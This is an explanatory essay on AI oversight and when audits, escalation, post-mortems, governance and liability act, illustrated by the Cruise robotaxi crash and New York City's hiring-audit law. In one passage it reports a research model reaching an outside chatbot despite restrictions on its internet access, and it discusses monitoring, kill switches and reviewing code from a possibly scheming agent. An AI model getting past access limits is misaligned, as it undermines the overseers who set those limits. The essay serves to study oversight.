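# Oversight of AI before, during and after failure: what audits, escalation, post-mortems, internal governance and liability can each catch

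## Five kinds of oversight and when each one acts

AI oversight means monitoring and reviewing AI systems and answering for what they do. A company may test a model before release, monitor it while customers use it, investigate failures, and have a board or safety committee review the decisions behind it. Regulators and courts can also intervene from outside the company. These activities happen at different times and draw on different information, so when an AI system fails, it helps to ask who could have noticed the fault and when. For example, a tester might find a fault months before it hurts anyone, while a court hears of it only after someone has been hurt.

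"Human oversight" usually means people watching a system while it runs, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define oversight more broadly and sort it partly by when it acts, so their framework is a good place to start.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood first distinguish oversight from control. Control directly constrains a system before or while it runs, as a speed limiter does on a lorry. Other examples are a hard limit in the software, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and a shutdown. Oversight happens at the level of management and policy, after the fact, or both, as when an inspector reads the lorry's logs.

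Red-teaming, where people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail, counts as oversight on this definition even though it happens before release, because red-teamers find weaknesses but don't remove them. Somebody else then has to retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back, and each of those is control. Manheim and Homewood therefore hold that all preventive oversight still needs control. They allow that a company might leave the weakness in place and watch for it after release, but watching prevents nothing unless the person watching can stop the system.

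*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead includes intervention in the definition of oversight. In its hospital example, a radiologist who spots a wrong AI reading and overrides it is overseeing throughout, whereas Manheim and Homewood would call the first step oversight and the second control. Gaube and colleagues include intervention because they worry, with good reason, about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm but give them no means of doing so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a similar standard from earlier research, under which an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, knowledge of what is going on, self-control and fitting intentions. Separating oversight from control is still useful for working out why a failure got through, because a problem nobody noticed needs a different repair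 from one that somebody noticed but couldn't stop.

The boundary between control and oversight depends on what counts as part of the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a human quality inspector works at the end of a factory line. If the system is only the machines, the inspector oversees it, but if it also includes the inspector, it is a controlled system with a human in the loop. They leave that choice to management, which is a little uncomfortable because a company could claim to have control without changing how anything works. As a safeguard, they require the company to explain what the arrangement achieves and how. They also warn that a human whose only job is to approve a computer's decision may add only the appearance of supervision.

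### The five kinds

Manheim and Homewood divide oversight into five kinds. They describe when each one acts, the conditions it needs and how it tends to fail, and they give examples.

| Kind | When | Examples | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive review | Before release | Red-teaming; pre-release audits; internal and external review | Support from management and other stakeholders; technical expertise; enough time; precise definitions of risk | Nobody anticipates the failure; test methods fall behind the models; too much attention to what is easy to test |
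| In-flight escalation ("human-above-the-loop") | During operation | Tiered escalation; adaptive autonomy | Policy that can change; continuous monitoring; clear definitions of failure | Institutional inertia; slow response; inability to identify or fix the failure |
| Management review | After the failure | Logging and anomaly detection; post-mortems; management reporting; public disclosure | Reliable instruments; resources for audit; an ombudsman and whistle-blower protection; strong safety culture; independent reporting channels | Late detection; irreversible harm; internal pressure; secrecy; worries about liability; wrong diagnosis of the cause |
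| Internal governance | After the failure | Review and audit systems; access restrictions | Strong safety culture; accountability to outsiders; power to enforce | Gaps in jurisdiction; no enforcement; routine |
| External oversight | After the failure | Liability; government and international oversight; third-party compliance reviews | Rules that exist in advance; early outside knowledge of risks and failures | Late detection; irreversible harm |

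Preventive review can stop a harm before anyone meets it, and it finds mostly what somebody thought to look for. With generative AI that is a severe limit. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, point out that the range of possible outputs is close to limitless, so nobody can protect comprehensively against the risks ahead of time. Guidance for companies leans on testing all the same. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), researchers pulled 831 recommended measures out of 13 documents. Testing and auditing was the most common of their 23 subcategories, with 127 measures, against 50 for monitoring after release. (They caution that frequency is no guide to importance, and some of those 127 audits also take place after release.)

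In-flight escalation passes a warning about a running system up to someone with the authority to stop or change it. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a version for healthcare in which AI agents check one another's reasoning, send difficult or risky cases to a higher tier of agents, and call in a human clinician under set conditions. The system often called in a clinician even when the agents were very confident (above 0.9 out of 1), because it had rated the case as high or critical risk. A rule that escalated cases only when confidence was low would have missed these.

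Escalation of this sort exists because nobody can approve every action. As AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, with approval requirements that loosen as an agent proves reliable. This is roughly what "adaptive autonomy" means in the table. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems wears down the skills overseers need. If this is right, overseers become less able to notice an agent's failures as its record of reliability grows.

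Management review is an organisation's examination of its own failures, through logs, internal reports and post-mortems (written accounts of what happened, why, and what will change). It has the longest list of failure modes in the table, probably because the people holding the evidence may also be the people it embarrasses. Manheim and Homewood say that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them, so this kind of oversight needs whistle-blower protection, among other things. Review can sometimes repair the damage, as when a bank finds a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. More often it helps prevent later failures, because managers take more care if they expect disclosure, the firm can avoid a repeat, and other firms get a warning.

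Internal governance means the standing bodies and rules, such as safety committees, boards and internal audit. Its characteristic weakness is routine, because a committee can hold every scheduled meeting and never ask the right question. In 2012, before the current AI era, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its automated order system. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that the firm had reviewed its risk controls largely by listing the existing ones and checking that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The SEC also found that the firm had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents.

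External oversight depends on the information outsiders receive. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice on regulating advanced AI partly on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. The table lists only two failure modes for external oversight, which seems too few. Elsewhere in their paper, Manheim and Homewood add industry influence over oversight bodies and laws that do not keep pace with the technology.

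### Problems with the timing labels

The "when" column is the least reliable part of the table, and anomaly detection is the clearest example. Manheim and Homewood place it under management review, after the failure, but their text uses it as the example of *preventive* oversight, in which software flags something odd and a person steps in. Both can be right, because the category depends on who reads the flag and how soon. If an analyst goes through flagged logs once a month, that is management review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes much the same kind of tool used for in-flight escalation, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every fragment of a word) and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators, which can page staff.

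Audits can take place both before and after a model's release. Mökander and colleagues distinguish audits of the company, audits of the model before its release, and audits of the products that others build on it, and they want product audits to continue while the product is in use. Internal governance also acts before a failure. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. Manheim and Homewood list access restrictions under internal governance, though by their paper's own definition these look like control.

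Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A court acts after the harm, but the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Manheim and Homewood call oversight that works this way "anticipatory".

I think the column combines the time when an overseer gets information with the time when someone behaves differently because of the oversight. With liability, the information comes after the harm, but any extra care comes before it. With a post-mortem, both come after the harm, and the people who benefit are those the next failure would have harmed.

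### The timing condition

To prevent a particular harm, oversight has to be quick enough:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $T_{\text{detect}}$ is the detection delay, the time from the start of the failure until someone able to act learns of it. $T_{\text{decide}}$ is the time that person takes to choose a response, and $T_{\text{act}}$ is the time the response takes to work. $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the failure to the damage. Manheim and Homewood describe the same problem as a speed mismatch, where harm arrives before people can understand and react.

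In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, there was confusion over whether it should have, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The delay came after the system had detected the problem.

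OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that if Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, which also stops the models. The 35 seconds cover only $T_{\text{act}}$, though. In August OpenAI had set a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert once its monitoring surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they couldn't. With the new switch, those limits add up to 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the switch accounts for less than one percent of that. Some alerts will move much faster, but the count begins only when the monitoring picks something up, and the behaviour may have started earlier.

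Harm can also build up over time. Knight Capital's router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those minutes. If it had accrued evenly, a stop after ten minutes would have been too late for the first $100 million but would have prevented the rest, so the condition applies to each part of the harm separately. Knight also had a chance to act before any of the harm occurred. The SEC found that 97 automated emails had identified an error before the market opened that morning. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

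Sometimes it is better to use control measures to slow the harm, so that oversight has time to act. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an AI agent that writes software, whose developer promises to take it down on finding that it is scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). The agent's code may already be in a product by then, so the paper proposes holding all code until it has passed review. Some discoveries will still come late, and for those the plan is to trace and remove everything the agent has contributed since its last clean check.

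### How much a layer catches

The timing condition applies to one failure at a time. For a stream of failures, Manheim and Homewood offer a rough measure for use where nothing better exists: coverage × detection × remediation. Here, coverage is the share of failures within what the overseers look at, detection is the share of those that they notice, and remediation is the share of noticed failures that they fix.

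With invented numbers:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

Out of 100 failures, 80 fall within view, the overseers notice 48, and they fix 24. The other 76 go unfixed, even though none of the three factors looks terrible. Raising coverage from 0.8 to 1.0 would lift the result from 0.24 to 0.30, whereas perfect remediation would double it to 0.48. A company that keeps adding tests while half its known problems sit unfixed is probably working on the wrong factor.

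If a second layer of oversight also catches 24 percent of failures, and the two layers fail independently, a failure gets past both with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. Together they catch about 42 percent. Ten such layers would catch about 94 percent. This optimistic calculation is the basis for "defence in depth", the practice of stacking safeguards so that safety doesn't depend on any single one.

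The 42 percent figure holds only if the two layers catch failures independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both work from the same log, which records only 60 percent of failures, and that each independently catches 40 percent of what the log records. Each layer still catches 24 percent of all failures (0.6 × 0.4), but together they catch 38 percent instead of 42. If both missed exactly the same failures, the second layer would add nothing. Even with more layers working from that log, the total could never exceed 60 percent.

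Shared causes of this kind are common. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes, their failures can become correlated. Problems that get past the first reviewers also tend to be the kind that reviewers miss. Engineers can reduce the risk from shared machinery. OpenAI, for instance, removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and arranged its network controls so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet. Shared people and habits are harder to separate. The table lists strong safety culture as a requirement for both management review and internal governance, so in a company where staff fear raising problems, the post-mortem and the committee will probably fail together, even though they are nominally two layers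 of oversight.

Good documentation can at least show when two methods of oversight depend on the same condition. Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven entries for each method of oversight or control: its name, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, the human involvement, the conditions that make it feasible, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. If the forms for two methods list the same condition, the methods are not independent. The forms can be used in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

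Manheim and Homewood also grade organisations on a five-level maturity model. At level 1, teams have not defined their risks, and Manheim and Homewood dismiss any controls they have as safety-washing. Level 2 teams publicise measures that miss key risks. Level 3 teams map risks and methods correctly and in public but lack a full process for monitoring them. At level 4, the mitigations match the risks, but only in some phases of development or without continuous monitoring. At level 5, they cover all appropriate risks, including those that makers of similar systems have disclosed, with public documentation even before internal use. The levels measure process and openness rather than how many failures an organisation catches, so an organisation could in principle get a high grade and still score poorly on coverage × detection × remediation.

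### Five properties of a failure

Which kind of oversight has a chance depends heavily on the failure itself, and five properties do most of the work.

The **speed** of harm sets the right-hand side of the timing condition. *AIR* (2026) presents an incident-response system that checks each step an AI agent takes, and contrasts this with conventional security breaches, which often take days to months to detect and contain. Even a regulator has a chance to act when harm takes months to build, but only preventive review and controls already in place can address harm that happens within seconds.

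**Reversibility** determines whether oversight that acts late can still undo the harm, as it can when the bank returns the money but not when someone has died. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria for the risks that call for preparation in advance. The company said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further.

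Failures vary in **visibility**. Some are obvious at once, while others are almost impossible to detect from any single case. A hiring system may be unfair to one group even though each decision looks reasonable on its own, and Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of what overseers must monitor across many decisions. Acting on a wrong prediction can also hide the error. If a crime-prediction system sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the prediction appears to come true.

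Preventive review depends more than the other kinds of oversight on whether anyone **foresaw** the failure, because it needs something to test for. Manheim and Homewood concede that the most advanced systems may bring "unknown unknowns", which put the whole idea of identifying risks beforehand in doubt. They recommend at least monitoring the risks that other firms have found.

Last, there may be no **identifiable victim**. A bereaved family knows it has suffered a loss and can look for a lawyer. A job applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that software was involved, and a small harm spread over millions of people gives none of them much reason to sue. A regulator with the power to demand records doesn't need a victim to come forward, but it needs some idea of which records to ask for.

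## The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023: every kind of oversight applied to one failure

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, operated the taxi. All five kinds of oversight played a part before or after the crash, and the public record is unusually full. Much of it comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and included in a filing (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined who knew what and whom they told, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines into one.

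### The crash

At about 9:29 pm the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the next lane, and its driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and its front wheel ran over her.

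The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again with the woman underneath, and it reached 7.7 mph before its final stop at 8.8 seconds. It stopped only because her body was interfering with the wheels, which the software registered as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent traced the second movement to an error in how the software classified the collision. The car's own body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, and the software lost track of her position and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. A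 correct map might have kept the car still despite the first error. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense, so the car would have passed a check that every component worked as designed.

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all is disputed. Cruise, in its own statement on the reports, wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her", and Exponent's summary leans the same way. But Koopman points to a calculation in the body of Exponent's report, under which braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have avoided contact. She was then 21.5 feet ahead of a car doing 18.4 mph. The deceleration needed to stop in a distance $d$ from speed $v$ is

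$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

which gives about 0.53 g (roughly half the acceleration of gravity), or 0.7 g if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman's reading is at least physically plausible.

### What the permits and testing had covered

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Cruise to operate without a safety driver, and the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had allowed the company to charge for rides. Driverless rides began in September 2021 and paid ones in June 2022. There were warnings before the crash, mostly about other problems. Cruise's cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a week after the CPUC's latest approval, one collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Koopman considers the interference with emergency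 crews ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early.

Cruise's engineers had foreseen that a car might hit a pedestrian and had written rules for what it should do next, but they hadn't provided for the software being wrong about where the person was. Cruise staff later used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through this kind of impact. Koopman replies that a developer's sense of which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. The engineers could have asked what the car does after any collision if its estimate of the victim's position is wrong, without having to imagine the Nissan's part in the crash.

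A cautious rule can also cover cases that nobody has imagined. In a follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely by making the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. Both are forms of control. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis had led the designers to prioritise clearing the lane quickly. If so, public pressure over stranded cars made a more serious failure more likely.

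### The first night

Nobody was supervising the car continuously, but remote-assistance contractors in Arizona could connect to it, and they did so within five seconds of the impact. A Cruise employee later interviewed them. According to the notes, one operator had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. (Quinn Emanuel could not check this with them. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.)

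The dragging began 1.83 seconds after the impact. No remote operator could have connected, understood the scene and sent a command in that time, so the timing condition from the previous section fails by a wide margin. A very quick operator might have shortened the dragging, which lasted about seven seconds. Operators could have prevented it only if the car had waited for them, and Cruise had not designed the car to do that.

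The contractors could still pass on what they knew, but people delayed the information. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, who were alerted by a bystander. The remote team described the event as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident staff rated it accordingly, then took two hours to raise the rating to major. Meanwhile a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved. Cruise told the contractor to bring the phone in and not to post the photos in the usual chat channel, apparently to protect the woman's privacy. The photos reached a company database at 2:23 am. A full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system sent no notification until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6:28 am.

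The information reached the company's crisis channel at 3:45 am, when an engineering director who had looked through the remote-assistance data posted that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The detection delay was therefore five seconds for contractors who could speak through the car, and more than six hours for managers who could ground the fleet or inform a regulator. Cruise had a written playbook for major accidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had dropped it that night because it was "too manually intensive".

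### What managers did with the information

More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 am where staff discussed the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By early afternoon, engineers had charted the car's movements. They asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix.

The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The record was one injured pedestrian in just over five million miles, which supports few conclusions because a standard 95 percent confidence interval for a single event runs from about one injury per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million. Management review had diagnosed the technical failure within 16 hours but left the cars on the road without fixing it. In terms of coverage × detection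 × remediation, remediation was zero for three weeks.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. For hours after they knew that the car had not stopped immediately after the impact, the company kept telling reporters that it had and showing them a video that ended before the dragging.

Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Before a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, a deputy general counsel at Cruise called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". The engineer presenting then had trouble with a home internet connection. At one point he paused the video after the first impact to take questions, and he never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV meeting an hour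 later went much the same way, although most of the Cruise staff there recalled playing the whole video. DMV officials recalled footage that ended at the first stop. A forensic check of the engineer's computer couldn't establish which account was right.

At 3:30 pm, city transport, police and fire officials watched the same video over a working connection. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and had the video replayed up to half a dozen times. The DMV later wrote that it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

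Written reports should have provided a second check. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving within a day, with an account of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's report, and the deputy general counsel who had called the dragging the biggest issue approved the report without any mention of it. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for news and received a reply about the woman's medical condition. The paralegal assumed the reply covered everything and reported no updates. No lawyer appears to have read that version before Cruise submitted it.

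Internal governance is less evident in this account. GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise but let it run largely on its own, and two executives decided whether to ground the fleet. GM pressed Cruise to describe the dragging in its next report to NHTSA, but Cruise submitted that report on 3 November, after the DMV had acted.

### The outside review

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after California suspended Cruise's permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators, and its remit did not include the safety of the cars.

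Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging before the 3 October meetings with regulators, and that Cruise should have told the regulators about it in words, regardless of what the video showed. It blamed this failure on poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to them. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead. Its best argument was that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA the same day, which would be odd if it were hiding the dragging from the DMV. But the firm also recorded second-hand accounts that a participant in the DMV meeting later said they had "dodged a bullet".

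Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted its permits and public trust back. There was more reason for that caution ten months later, when Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel's chronology remains the best account of who knew what, but the firm's conclusion about motive now looks generous.

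### Sanctions, and how long they took

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars might not respond safely in accidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 of its driving systems. The new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. The recall dealt only with the pullover, not with the car's failure to anticipate the collision beside it.

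In December, the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for incomplete and misleading statements, and Cruise offered to settle for $75,000. By the time Cruise published the Quinn Emanuel report in January, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, IoT World Today reported.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its one-day and ten-day reports, and to report every 90 days for at least two years on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. A review of its older filings found four more that needed extra detail, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The criminal case ended in November with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets conditions. According to the U.S. Attorney's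 Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, those included a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years. The management review also helped lighten the penalty, because prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results.

Cruise also settled privately with the injured woman. Press reports in May 2024 put the sum at $8 million to $12 million, and neither federal settlement mentions it.

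| Date | Time since crash | Response | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | 5 seconds | Remote contractors connect | First people at Cruise to see or hear the dragging |
| 3 October, 3:45 am | 6 hours | Engineer posts in crisis channel | Managers can now act |
| 3 October, 3:30 pm | 18 hours | City officials watch the full video | First discussion of the dragging with officials |
| 6 October | 4 days | *Forbes* publishes a city politician's account | The public learns of the dragging |
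| 16 October | 14 days | NHTSA opens an investigation | Links the crash to three other pedestrian incidents |
| 24 October | 22 days | DMV suspends permits | Takes the driverless cars off California's roads |
| 2 November | 31 days | Recall of 950 systems | A software fix for the pullover |
| 3 November | 32 days | Updated crash report to NHTSA | First filing under the reporting order to describe the dragging |
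| 1 December | 60 days | CPUC order | Challenges Cruise's public statements as well as its omissions |
| 24 January 2024 | 114 days | Quinn Emanuel report | Who knew what, and when |
| 26 September 2024 | 360 days | Federal consent order | $1.5 million penalty; regular reports on the whole fleet |
| 14 November 2024 | 409 days | Criminal settlement | Admission of responsibility; $500,000 fine; risk of prosecution for three years |

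The technical failure and the disclosure failure came to light in different ways. Cruise's own engineers found the technical failure, the DMV took the cars off the road, and Cruise issued a repair through the recall. City officials exposed the disclosure failure by watching a video carefully and, it seems, talking to the state. NHTSA, which had its own copy of the video, raised the dragging with Cruise on 13 October. Both federal penalties were for what Cruise wrote about the crash, and only the private settlement compensated anyone for the injury.

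Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. That may be right, but the DMV also gave a safety reason, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, perhaps sooner. In December 2024 Cruise was closing its robotaxi programme, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. This was less than three months into the consent order, so NHTSA must have had little left to supervise under its new reporting regime. It is hard to say how much the crash contributed to a closure 14 months later.

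### Crash-reporting rules in 2026

The Standing General Order covers only vehicles, and AI developers are subject to separate incident-reporting laws. Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order in late 2024 because the team considered the data it required "excessive", although investigations of six companies had used that data. NHTSA kept the order but loosened it. The third amendment, in force from June 2025, gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, up from the one day Cruise had been given.

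In 2026 the government has been making it easier to deploy driverless cars while planning new safety rules for them. In June NHTSA dropped AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for makers and operators of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July it let Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox deploy cars that do not meet parts of eight federal vehicle standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports a new condition on that exemption, under which NHTSA authorises operations in stages as the technology matures. The regulator can therefore control deployment before harm occurs, at least for Zoox.

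Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration is still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The same month, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, along with a pilot programme that could override state laws. Such a programme might limit what state regulators can do, and it was a state regulator that suspended Cruise's permits. NHTSA is also updating its federal guidance for the first time since 2017 and has asked for public comment. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash among the topics.

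## Bias in hiring software: New York City's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

The Cruise crash happened at a known time and place, and the company's staff knew within seconds that something was wrong. Biased hiring software can do harm for years without any such event, because each applicant sees only a rejection, which is how most job applications end.

Audits and lawsuits now both address this harm in the United States. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. In California, job applicants are suing Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, alleging that its screening tools discriminate.

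Applicants can seldom detect bias from their own results. Suppose a perfectly fair tool passes 3 percent of applications. Someone who applies for 100 jobs then has about a 5 percent chance of being rejected every time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$), if the outcomes are independent. Among 10,000 such people, nearly 500 would be rejected 100 times without any discrimination. Telling bias from bad luck requires comparing the results of whole groups, and usually only employers and their suppliers hold those records.

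### What Local Law 144 requires

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DCWP's rules narrow this considerably. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three situations that count: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several therefore doesn't have to audit the software,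 even if another employer using the same software does.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another form of assessment, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

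Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. Applicants cannot sue under the law. It places duties on employers and employment agencies but none on the vendors that build and train most of the tools.

### The impact ratio

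The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, and the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

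Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.70 would justify a closer look. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied, which is one reason for caution. If 100 men and 100 women applied, a fair tool would produce a gap as large as the one above by chance about 7 percent of the time, but with 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

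Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70, or 0.30, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Illinois, by contrast, has since January 2026 treated the use of AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions as a civil rights violation, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

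### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy, so an employer can comply fully without learning whether its software rejects people over 40. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and colleagues that attributes this narrow scope partly to industry lobbying. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted a fifth of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

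Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the ratios exclude them. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83 percent of audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. They worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected $s$ of $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ further applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

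$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In this example, the tool selected 28 of 100 women. With 50 more applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be as low as 28/150, or 0.19, if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, and as high as 78/150, or 0.52, if all 50 were women whom it selected. Given the men's rate of 0.40, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.47 to 1.30. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are extreme. When they assumed such extremes, 70 percent of the ratios they tested could fall below 0.8, but the figure dropped to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

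Many tools give each applicant a score, and for these the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers, however, interview half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

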